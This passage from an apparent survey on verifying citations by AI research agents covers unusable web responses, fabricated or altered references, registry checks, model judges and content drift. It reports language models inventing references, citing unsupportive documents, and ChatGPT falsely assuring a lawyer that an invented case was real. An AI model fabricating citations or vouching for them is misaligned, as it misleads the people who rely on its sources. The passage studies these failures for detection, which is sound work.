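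All the requests came from one location over three days, and refusals depend on where a request comes from. Both of Zhang's clients also identified themselves as ordinary desktop Chrome, and an agent that identifies itself as a bot may be refused more often.

The random paths are a cleaner measurement because nobody has to judge whether the page exists. Of the sites that answered, 13.1% returned a 200 status code. If models invent addresses on a similar mix of sites, a true fabrication rate of 5% would appear as about 4.3% in Rao and colleagues' test. Gaps in the web archive can cause a much larger overestimate.

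Few of these soft 404s are obvious. Only 42 of the 172 redirected to the home page, and DeepSeek labelled 28 of them as ordinary content, because a home page or a listing looks normal to a reader who doesn't know which page the client requested. Comparing the responses to two random paths worked better, as they were at least 80% similar in 133 of 170 cases.

### Detecting an unusable response

Zhang tested ten ways of deciding from the static response alone whether a page is usable. Recall is the share of unusable responses that a detector flags, and a false alarm is a usable page that it flags. Zhang tuned the thresholds on separate sites, aiming for at most 5% false alarms. The scores are for the reviewed sample of 195 usable pages and 99 unusable responses, 68 of them real pages and 31 random paths.

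| Detector | Recall, all unusable | Recall, real pages only | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status code | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Phrases typical of bot checks and blocks | 6% | 9% | 2% |
| Redirect from a deep link to the home page | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| Block detector in crawl4ai, an open-source crawler | 25% | 25% | 2% |
| Similarity to a random path on the same site | 35% | 7% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted to name the type | 57% | 50% | 6% |
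| Text length | 76% | 81% | 7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 82% | 82% | 13% |
| Combined rule | 86% | 79% | 6% |
| Text classifier | 91% | 87% | 13% |

The combined rule flags a response if a deep link redirected to the home page, if the text has a similarity of at least 0.3 with the response to a random path, or if there are fewer than 930 characters of text (around 150 words). Zhang measures similarity by shared three-word sequences, which gives lower values than comparing single words as in the worked example, so the 0.3 threshold is closer to Ware and colleagues' 0.9 than it looks.

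On real pages, the combined rule does no better than text length alone, because shells, bot checks and block pages are nearly all short. The random-path comparison helps with addresses that have no page behind them. It caught 97% of the random paths but only 7% of the unusable real pages. A fabricated address on a soft-404 site should behave much like a random path, so the comparison is worth the extra request when the agent can't trace an address to its search results. For an address that a search tool returned, a length check catches most unusable pages.

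The text classifier is a simple statistical model of the words and characters in a page. Its recall is five points higher than the combined rule's (seven on real pages), but it raises more than twice as many false alarms. It flagged 27% of usable cited sources, while the combined rule flagged 9%. Fourteen of the classifier's 26 false alarms were ordinary articles, listings and home pages with nothing visibly wrong. When Zhang reset the thresholds so that each detector had 5% false alarms on the reviewed sample, the combined rule's recall was 84% and the classifier's was 69%. The combined rule therefore looks like the better choice for checking citations, although the samples are small (33 usable cited sources).

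Qwen3-32B recognised only a third of the shells because it mistook menus, footers and promotional text for content. The combined rule made the same kind of mistake less often. Of the 14 unusable responses it missed, nine were shells with enough navigation or licence text to exceed 930 characters, such as sports pages whose scores load by script. Three others were error or substitute pages among the cited sources, for which Zhang had no random path to compare. An agent could request one.

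None of these detectors checks the page against what it should contain. A browsing agent usually can, because it has the title from the search result or the reference and can look for it in the text. Zhang didn't test this. It should help with the long shells and the substitute pages, though a shell can contain the right title without the article.

### When to render

The simplest remedy for shells is to render every page, but in Zhang's tests the median rendered fetch took 19.7 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for a static fetch. Zhang used the automatic labels to calculate how long different policies would have taken on the 920 held-out pages that returned a 200.

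| Policy | Pages with usable content | Unusable static pages accepted | Pages rendered | Mean time per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never render | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% | 2.5 s |
| Always render | 80.3% | 0% | 100% | 20.6 s |
| Render if the combined rule flags the page | 81.4% | 7.8% | 19.6% | 5.8 s |
| Render if the text classifier flags the page | 81.6% | 6.4% | 22.9% | 6.6 s |

Rendering only the flagged pages takes less than a third of the time of rendering all pages and yields slightly more usable content, because some pages work only in a static fetch. For 6.5% of the pages that a static fetch retrieved properly, the rendered fetch failed, returned no text, or returned a block page or consent notice.

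The 0% for "always render" is a little misleading because it means only that the agent never relies on a static page. After rendering, 19.7% of the pages still had no usable content. An agent that trusts whatever the browser shows will accept those pages, so the rendered text needs the same check as the static text. The browser also got a 200 for 43.5% of the pages that had returned a 401, 403 or 429 to the static fetch, but some of those responses will be bot checks.

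Rendering also matters when a static copy is only partly complete. Where both fetches returned content, the static copy kept a median of 98.5%, but 17.3% of pages lost more than a tenth of their sentences and figures. A length check won't detect this loss. An agent that can't find a number in a static copy should therefore render the page before concluding that the source doesn't contain it. Rendering can miss content too. Zhang opened 50 pages in a normal desktop browser and found that, for 3 of the 47 that could be judged, the automated browser had missed main content that a person could see.

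### How the error spreads into measurements of citations

ExpertQA includes a passage of evidence from 2023 for each claim. Zhang used these passages to test what happens when a study re-fetches cited sources and treats every HTTP 200 response as the cited page. For 6,156 pairs of a claim and a cited address, a language model judged whether the 2023 passage supported the claim and whether the current page still did. Zhang counted a pair as "silent drift" if the passage supported the claim and the address still returned a 200, but the live page no longer supported the claim. Pages do change after someone cites them, which is called content drift, but a bot check that returns a 200 is counted the same way because it doesn't support the claim either.

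When every HTTP 200 response counted as content, 21.9% of the pairs with a supporting passage appeared to have drifted (274 of 1,254). When Zhang excluded unusable responses, the figure fell to 5.8% (57 of 981). The other 217 apparent drifts were 96 error, substitute or parked pages, 73 block pages or bot checks, and 48 shells or partial pages. The combined rule gave 10.2%, which removed much of the inflation but not all of it.

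The share of pairs that a study could check also fell, from 52.6% to 40.5%. For dead links, the error is in the opposite direction. By status code, 11.8% of the cited addresses were dead, but 16.0% no longer served the cited content when error, substitute and parked pages were included. The Pew Research Center's study of vanished pages counted only error codes, so it would have missed pages of this kind.

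Counting unusable responses as drift can also distort comparisons between systems. Some of ExpertQA's answers used sources from Google, and others used sources from Sphere, a fixed collection of web pages. Among the systems that retrieved sources before writing, apparent drift was 16.5% with Google and 33.3% with Sphere. With unusable responses excluded, the figures were 5.3% and 6.2%, so most of the apparent difference came from how easily a program could fetch the pages. The exact sizes are uncertain because the lower percentages are based on 6 to 26 drifted pairs per system, and the language model that judged drift saw a different set of pages under each method.

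## Invented and altered bibliographic references

Language models also cite documents without giving a web address. A reference may consist of an author, title, journal and year, sometimes with an identifier such as a DOI, and court cases have their own reference format. With no page to fetch, the agent has to look the document up in a registry, a database of what publishers or courts have issued.

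### The kinds of false reference

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted 100 fabricated references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, had found them in 53 of the 4,841 papers it scanned. Three kinds make up 97 of the 100:

- **Wholly invented (66).** No detail belongs to a real paper. One reference credits "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an article on avatars in a real engineering journal, which never published it.
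- **Altered (27).** Real and false details are mixed. One gives the correct authors of a 2020 paper on power systems with the wrong title, volume and page numbers.
- **Invented title with a real identifier (4).** One reference to a paper on "few-shot learning" has a working arXiv number, which leads to a paper by other people with another title.

The other three are two unfinished templates (one lists its author as "Firstname Lastname") and a plausible title under a real researcher's surname.

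The 4% figure understates the problem with identifiers, because Ansari also gave each reference a secondary label, and for 29 more references that label was a real identifier attached to the wrong paper. About a third of the sample could therefore fool a reader who checks only that the link works. Ansari classified the references alone, but *Hallucination Detector* (2026) found nearly the same split in the same 100 references, using a program that compares each field with Semantic Scholar, a large index of papers. Both analyses include only references that GPTZero caught, so altered references, which are harder to spot, may be more common than the 27% figure suggests.

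A wrong identifier doesn't prove that the paper is invented. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study of medical references generated by GPT-4 and other early models, in which only 16–20% of the references to real papers had the correct DOI.

### Matching a reference against a registry

An agent can check a reference in six steps:

1. If the reference has an identifier, look it up. Crossref registers the DOIs of most journal articles, and DataCite those of many datasets and preprints. Smaller agencies also issue DOIs, for instance in Japan and China, so a DOI that Crossref doesn't know may still be valid. PubMed and arXiv have their own lookups.
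2. Fetch the registry's record of the title, authors, venue and year.
3. Normalise both versions. This means putting them in lower case, removing punctuation and accents, and reducing authors to surnames.
4. Compare the titles, authors and years.
5. If there is no identifier, or its record is for a different paper, search by title. A search often returns its nearest matches even when the paper doesn't exist, so each result has to pass step 4 as well.
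6. If a record matches, check whether the paper has been retracted.

For titles, several checkers use a similarity score based on the Levenshtein distance, lev(a, b), which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other:

similarity(a, b) = 1 − lev(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two strings. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at 0.9 and found that only 0.4% of references in real papers scored at or below it, compared with 50.3% of references generated by language models.

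They also found a reference to "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". The real title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". Changing the cited title to the real one requires inserting "data processing" (16 characters with a space) and deleting "under data shift" (17 with a space). The longer title has 77 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 33/77 ≈ 0.57. The checker flags the reference, although the paper exists and a search for its authors and main title words would find it.

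The opposite can happen too. One of Ansari's altered references has a perfect title:

| Field | Reference | Published paper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | MuSR: Testing the limits of chain-of-thought with multistep soft reasoning | Same | Match |
| Authors | Sprague, Ye, Richardson, Durrett | Sprague, Ye, Bostrom, Chaudhuri, Durrett | Two missing, one added |
| Venue | EMNLP | ICLR | Mismatch |
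| Year | 2023 | 2024 | One year apart |

A checker that compares only titles would pass this reference. The checker that Abbonato (2026) describes in *CheckIfExist* also scores authors. When the title matches well and the authors don't, it computes

confidence = title score − 0.5 × (100 − author score)

Three of the five real authors appear in the reference, so the author score is 60 and the confidence is 100 − 20 = 80. Penalties for the author mismatch, the added name and the wrong venue take off another 40 to 60 points. The agent can easily repair the reference by replacing its details with those in the record. A wholly invented reference needs a new source, as does a fabricated address.

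The comparison needs to allow for small differences. *CiteAudit* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker in which a language model compares each reference with search results. For academic papers, it requires the same words in the title but accepts initials, shortened author lists and a gap of up to two years between preprint and publication. When the researchers replaced the model with exact string matching, the checker still caught every fake, but fewer than a quarter of the references it flagged were fake.

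Models do much worse when they judge a reference without a controlled lookup. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and asked which were valid. Accuracy averaged 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had switched on web search through a third-party service but caution that this may not have activated the models' full search tools. It is safer for the program running the agent to fetch the records and leave the model to resolve unclear matches.

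The retraction check comes last because it needs a confirmed record. Crossref includes retraction notices and the database compiled by the news site Retraction Watch, and PubMed labels retracted articles. A preprint and its journal version usually have separate identifiers, so an agent should check both records where they exist to avoid missing a retraction by the journal. A retracted paper is still a real document, and an answer may cite it for good reason, for example in a history of the dispute, but the reader needs to know that it was retracted.

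### Court cases

References to American court decisions usually give a volume, a reporter (a series that publishes decisions) and a first page, as in *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954). An agent can look up the volume and page in a case-law database, such as the free CourtListener, and check that the parties, court and year match the reference.

The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York in which lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", 925 F.3d 1339. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case, and it had answered yes. The invented name was attached to a real citation, which leads to a page of *J.D. v. Azar*, an unrelated decision, so comparing the parties' names exposes the error.

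Many real court decisions never appear in a reporter, so a failed lookup is weaker evidence that one was invented. The agent can try the court's docket number instead. The nearest equivalent of a retraction is a later decision that overrules the case. Commercial services called citators, such as Shepard's and KeyCite, track these later decisions, and an agent without access to a citator can't be confident that a case is still good law.

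### How common false references are

Xu and colleagues asked the same 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, for references in 40 areas of computer science. Of the 331,809 references they could read, 50.3% had no matching title. The rate ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. It also rose with the supposed year of publication, from 27.6% for 2000 to 98.8% for 2025, so a very recent reference that a model produces from memory is especially suspect.

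Many false references have since reached published work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, the social-science repository SSRN and the biomedical archive PubMed Central. They first searched for each title in two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1%. They then removed non-academic items, repaired badly extracted titles and looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

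Some genuine references always fail such a search, so Zhao and colleagues took the share of unmatched references before language models came into wide use as the normal error rate and counted only the excess. They didn't try to label individual references as fake. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. If those trends continued to December, the four collections gained an estimated 146,932 non-existent references in 2025.

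The researchers call this a lower bound, and it does leave out references that combine a real title with false details. However, works cited in 2025 had less time to be indexed than those cited in 2021, which could inflate the excess somewhat. The researchers' sensitivity tests gave similar results, and the rate was higher in arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), so most of the increase is probably real.

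*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that an audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references among about 97 million in PubMed Central, or one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues' rate for the same archive is much higher, at about one in 370. The audit's rate is probably lower mainly because it checked only references with a DOI or PubMed ID, and many invented references have neither. The audit also covers earlier years with fewer fakes, from January 2023 to February 2026, but that can't explain a gap this large. Both studies found a steep rise. In the audit, the share of papers with a fabricated reference went from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

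Two studies counted conference papers with invalid or non-existent references and confirmed each case by hand. Xu and colleagues found at least one invalid reference in 1.07% of 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences. The yearly rate averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three language processing conferences. They found non-existent references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%).

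### Why most flagged references can be genuine

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 references are fake and that a checker is right 90% of the time on both fake and genuine ones. It flags 9 of the 10 fakes, but it also flags 10% of the 990 genuine references, which is 99. Of the 108 flagged references, only 9 (8%) are fake. In general, if p is the share of fakes, s the share of fakes that the checker flags and f the share of genuine references that it flags:

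share of flagged references that are fake = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

The same checker gives very different results as p changes:

| Share of fakes | Fakes flagged per 1,000 | Genuine flagged per 1,000 | Flagged references that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (arXiv papers, August 2025) | 3.6 | 99.6 | 3% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 35% (biomedical references from 2026 models) | 315 | 65 | 83% |

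When a checker flags a reference, the agent should consider where the reference came from. If the model produced it from memory, it is probably fake. If the agent copied it from a published paper's bibliography, it is probably genuine and the search has failed. In that case, a second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. For example, searching a second index won't help much with a book that neither index covers.

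Audits of conference papers show that many flagged references are genuine. Xu and colleagues' program flagged 2,530 references. Sixteen assistants spent about a month checking them and found that 739 (29%) were invalid, 1,301 were genuine and 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. Sakai and colleagues' program flagged 2,950 papers, of which 295 (10%) contained a non-existent reference. The share rose from 5% among papers with one flagged reference to 77% among those with four or more, so several failures in one bibliography are much stronger evidence of an invented reference than a single failure.

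Yuan and colleagues tested their checker on two sets of references. The first had 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 fakes made by altering real ones. The second had 2,889 genuine references and 467 false ones from real manuscripts. The checker caught every fake in both sets, with 97% accuracy on each. Its F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.97 on the first set and 0.90 on the second.

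The checker wrongly flagged 4.7% of the genuine references in the first set and 3.5% in the second. Its F1 score fell because fakes were 41% of the first set and only 14% of the second. If 1% of references were fake and the checker performed as it did on the second set, about 23% of its flags would be correct.

Its perfect detection may also overstate its ability. The researchers kept a generated fake only if a search followed by human review found no matching record, which removes cases that would confuse a checker that relies on search. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 96.5% on the set with generated fakes to 55.9% on the real cases. It flagged none of the genuine references in the first set but 1,380 in the second, so good results on generated fakes may not carry over to the messier references in real manuscripts.

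Badalova and Mayr ran five public checkers on 104 references from three documents, of which 33 had problems and 71 were genuine:

| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The sample is small, and some of the errors came from extracting references from PDFs, a step that an agent can skip when it already has the reference as text. The other causes also affect agents:

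- **Books.** Many older books have no DOI, and a new edition changes the year. Library catalogues are a better place to look than Crossref.
- **Work in other languages.** The reference may give a translated title while the registry has the original, and there may be several ways to write an author's name in Latin letters.
- **Grey literature.** Government reports, standards and working papers come out through channels that scholarly indexes cover poorly. The issuing organisation's own site is usually the best place to check.
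- **Registry errors.** Sakai and colleagues found a real paper whose title Semantic Scholar had cut short, and another that had lost its first author in both Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar.

CheckIfExist's published procedure may also report a genuine preprint's authors as fabricated. It searches Crossref first and, if the result is poor, uses Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex only to compare author lists. If Crossref lacks the preprint and returns an unrelated paper, the author lists won't match.

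*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) adds a third verdict, "potential", to "real" and "hallucinated". It covers name variants, non-academic sources that bibliographic indexes can't confirm, and minor details that no public record contains. Their checker caught 97.1% of 957 fabricated references from rejected conference submissions. That set contained no genuine references, so the test didn't measure false alarms, and conference organisers had already spotted all the fakes. Still, an agent needs something like the third verdict, because otherwise it has to call every book it can't find either real or fake.

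### Fake references that other papers cite

A fake reference becomes harder to detect after it appears in a published paper. Searches for the fake title may then return that paper, and other authors may copy the reference. Zhao and colleagues checked the published PubMed Central versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and 85.3% of those references were still there.

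Google Scholar also creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' bibliographies. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that matched no real publication. Sakai and colleagues describe one, a supposed 2024 conference paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", which at least two real papers cite. An agent that searches for the title will find an entry with authors, a venue and a year, but the conference never published the paper.

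Copying also spreads errors about real papers. The wrong AugMix title appears in 16 of the papers that Xu and colleagues examined and has 220 citations in Google Scholar. They found that the "cite" button on OpenReview, the site where many AI conferences review papers, returned the wrong title, which may be where the error began. People made these mistakes by copying, so a false reference doesn't prove that a paper's authors used a language model.

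Models may also learn fake references from contaminated papers. Ansari found that one of the NeurIPS fakes also appeared in the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari suggests that a model picked it up from its training data, but the NeurIPS authors could also have copied it directly.

Contamination can affect the measurements too. In their last step, Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. This step accepts real works that are poorly indexed, but also any fake that enough authors have copied.

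A better rule for an agent, used by Yuan and colleagues' checker, is to ignore evidence that comes only from other papers' bibliographies. The agent should look for a record from someone who handled the document itself, such as the publisher's page, a DOI record, the conference's table of contents or a library catalogue. Google Scholar labels entries "CITATION" when it has found them only in references, so an agent can recognise these and keep looking.

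## Real documents that do not support the citation

A citation can pass every check described so far and still be wrong. In *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a test of biomedical agents, one question concerned the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines. A model answered that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91% and cited a PubMed ID. The ID belongs to a real article, an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial in its text, but it gave the wrong identifier.

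A wrong-document citation leads to a real document that does not support the claim. Readers can see that a dead link is a problem, but many will accept a link to a real journal article as proof without comparing the article with the claim. Jeong therefore suspects that these citations are more hazardous than fabricated ones, but did not test this hypothesis on readers. Automated checks can also miss these citations, because the address works and the registry has a record. A real identifier attached to an invented title is easier to catch, because the title does not match the record. When a citation gives only an identifier, the agent has to compare the document itself with the claim.

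### How often it happens

Jeong collected 4,863 citations from three open-weight models that answered unsolved biomedical questions using ten tools for searching databases such as PubMed. About 35 of the identifiers (0.7%) did not exist. A first check had overstated this figure more than tenfold because it counted temporary rate-limit failures as missing records. GLM-5.1 had the highest rate of nonexistent identifiers, about 15%, and most of these were clinical trial numbers that it wrote from memory.

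When a citation led to a record, a judge model rated whether the title and abstract supported the claim fully, partly or not at all. Jeong used GLM-5.1 as the main judge and then repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | Citations judged | Full support | Partial support | No support | No support, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
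| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

DeepSeek-V4 supplied 72% of the citations, so the overall rates mostly reflect that model. The true rate could be lower than either judge's figure. People without medical training flagged fewer citations and agreed only weakly with the model's verdicts (Cohen's kappa of 0.29 and 0.51), while the two model judges agreed with each other much more (0.755). No medical experts have checked the verdicts yet. Judging from abstracts alone doesn't seem to explain the failures, because a repeat with the full text of 149 papers gave a rate of 16.1%.

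Jeong also had a model write reference answers to the questions. Nearly all the PubMed IDs in these answers existed, but about 74% of the cited papers did not support the claims they were cited for. An agent therefore shouldn't treat citations in another model's answer as checked.

Onweller and colleagues, whose link tests appear above, found many more failures in commercial models. Their judge passed a citation only if the page supported the facts in the claim, and failed it if the facts were contradicted, absent or uncertain.

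| Model | Page on the right topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The two studies' results differ less than their headline numbers do. Jeong's 15.9% leaves out partial support, and only 37.4% of those citations had full support. Onweller and colleagues' figures may also be too harsh. Their program assigned a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that had no citation. If the citation was meant only for the last sentence, the others would usually count as failures.

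As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the cited pages stayed on topic. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload. That is plausible, but longer research may also produce longer passages with fewer citations, to which the program would give low scores.

### Checking a quotation and a claim

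An agent that has the document's text can check a citation in four steps.

1. **Normalise the text.** The agent puts the quotation and the document in lower case, replaces curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, and reduces line breaks and repeated spaces to single spaces. PDFs often split words across lines, so it also helps to remove hyphens between letters. Digits, decimal points and minus signs have to stay, or "1.5" would match "15".
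2. **Search for the quoted words.** If an exact search fails, the agent can look for a near match, but it should then compare the two versions word by word. Deleting "not" from a 104-character sentence changes four characters, including a space, so the similarity score used earlier for titles would still be 0.96.
3. **Locate the supporting passage.** If there is no quotation, the agent can search the document for the claim's names, dates and figures. It can also ask a model to copy out the passage that supports the claim, and then search for the copied words to make sure the model hasn't invented them.
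4. **Judge whether the passage entails the claim.** A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. Each part of the claim needs its own verdict.

The third step should cover the whole document. Onweller and colleagues gave their topic judge only the first 5,000 characters of each page, which may not extend past the introduction of a long report.

A matching quotation isn't enough to complete the fourth step, because a document can contain a sentence without endorsing it. The agent has to read the surrounding text, since the sentence may describe a view that is later rejected. Claims also go beyond their sources in small ways, such as by extending a result for one age group to everyone or treating a correlation as a cause.

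Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, give an example of a citation that fails because one word in the claim is wrong. The claim is that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms used to approximate a function near a point, and the citation leads to an online calculus textbook. The textbook covers Taylor series, so the citation passes a topic check, but it fails because the textbook defines the series as an infinite sum.

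### How far to trust a model judge

Leung and colleagues tested how well eight models judge whether a source supports a claim, using 624 pairs of claims and sources. The pairs came from one long report on 25 subjects, in which the researchers had altered about 60% of the claims. The source supported the claim in only 18.4% of the pairs, according to labels that six models proposed and a person reviewed.

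The judges' F1 scores for support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. If a judge scoring 0.75 made as many wrong rejections as wrong acceptances, it would reject about 29 of the 115 supported pairs and accept about 29 of the 509 unsupported ones, so about a quarter of the citations it passed would be bad. In an ordinary report, where fewer citations are bad, a larger share of its rejections would be mistakes, as with flagged references.

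The more expensive judges did little better than the cheaper ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but the confidence intervals of all eight judges overlapped, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.724 at about a twenty-eighth of the price. Opus 4.6 was also one of the six models that proposed the labels, which may have helped it. The pairs on which those six models disagreed were the hardest, and each model matched the person's decision on support in only 43% to 67% of them.

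Judges do better with a short passage. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical claims backed by verbatim quotes, two people labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotes. The judge agreed with one of them on 91.4% of the pairs and with the other on 88.6%, about as often as they agreed with each other (91.4%). Whenever the judge and a person disagreed, the judge was stricter.

Some disagreements about whether a source supports a claim reflect different standards rather than mistakes. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with another on 80% to 90%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, apparently because it judged overstatement more strictly.

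These results support using a model to sort citations, provided it also returns the passage its verdict is based on. For an important claim, an agent can ask two model judges from different companies and treat the citation as unresolved if they disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, since Jeong's two judges agreed with each other more than they agreed with people.

### Citations added after the fact

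A document can also support a claim without having been the basis for it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* calls a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected what the model wrote. A model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany may cite a page that confirms this, which is correct but unfaithful. It may also cite a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there, which is a wrong-document citation.

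The researchers tested for this second kind of shallow matching in Command R+, a model built to answer from retrieved documents. They took short phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other documents and asked the questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

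The last figure means little without a control, because the model might have cited those documents again anyway. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with controls on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When nothing was planted, the model again cited every document it had cited before, as expected. For relevant documents it had not cited before, planting four words moved the citation in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These rates are far below 57%, but the model and the scoring both differed.

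In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

This shows that the model chose its citation partly by matching words. The model could still have taken the fact from the Ledger article and then attached the wrong number, so the result doesn't show that the answer came from memory. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers, which did no better. The experiment could detect a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller improvement remains possible.

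The check in the previous section would catch the cartoon, but when a document does support a claim, reading it cannot show whether the model used it. The risk is lower if the agent first selects a passage and then writes the sentence from it, and the program attaches the passage's address.

### Pages that change after the citation

A citation that was accurate when the agent wrote it can later stop matching its source because the page's content has changed, a problem called content drift. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the IceCube neutrino observatory's home page, which changed dramatically between May and August 2009. By contrast, a data table on a University of Hawaii site was identical after 19 years.

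Jones and colleagues examined about 1.06 million links to ordinary web pages in scientific articles from 1997 to 2012. To establish what each page said when it was cited, they searched 19 web archives for one snapshot from before the article's publication and one from after. If the two texts were nearly the same, the page had probably not changed in between. Only about 30% of the links had matching snapshots. For more than three quarters of those links, the live page's content had drifted from the snapshots.

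They measured changes in the text, though, and many changes leave the cited fact in place. When Zhang tested for support instead of text similarity, only 5.8% of the ExpertQA citations had drifted, excluding unusable responses. The collections differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that pages change far more often than they stop supporting a particular claim.

The usual remedy is to cite a dated archive snapshot along with the live address. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) describes "Robust Links", a scheme in which the author archives a page when citing it and adds information to the link so that readers can open either version. Perma.cc offers a similar service, first proposed for legal citations. An agent can do the same in three steps:

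1. Ask an archive to save the page as soon as the agent decides to cite it.
2. Open the snapshot and search for the supporting passage, since the archive may have saved a bot check or an empty shell.
3. Give the original address, the snapshot's address and the date.

Snapshots also help with older citations. The address of a Wayback Machine snapshot includes a 14-digit capture time, so 20090508003554 means 8 May 2009 at 00:35:54. If the passage appears in a snapshot from around the date of the citation but not on the live page, the page has changed and the citation was originally sound. The agent should still check the live page, because the publisher may have removed the passage to correct a mistake.

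### What the benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks score how well research agents cite, but most assume that the cited source exists. The research questions in *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cover 22 fields, and Rao and colleagues used them under the name DRBench. To score citations, a model extracts each statement with the web address it cites and removes duplicates. A tool then fetches the page's text, and a judge model decides whether the text supports the statement. "Citation accuracy" is the share of statement-address pairs that pass, and "effective citations" is the average number that pass per task.

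The number of supported citations matters because a system can have high accuracy by citing very little. GPT-4o with search had 88% accuracy but fewer than five supported citations per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research had 81% accuracy and 111 supported citations per task.

The benchmark doesn't separately test whether an address exists. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a citation accuracy of 93.7%, yet only 91.5% of its addresses still resolved when Rao and colleagues checked them. The scoring may leave out pages that fail to load, or some pages may have disappeared between the scoring and the check.

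Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine systems. They represent each answer as two tables with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In table C, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In table F, it is 1 if the source supports the statement, according to a judge model. Then:

citation accuracy = Σ(C × F) / ΣC

citation thoroughness = Σ(C × F) / ΣF

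In one example, four of an answer's seven citations are correct, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The listed sources support its statements in ten places, and the correct citations cover four of them, so its thoroughness is 4/10.

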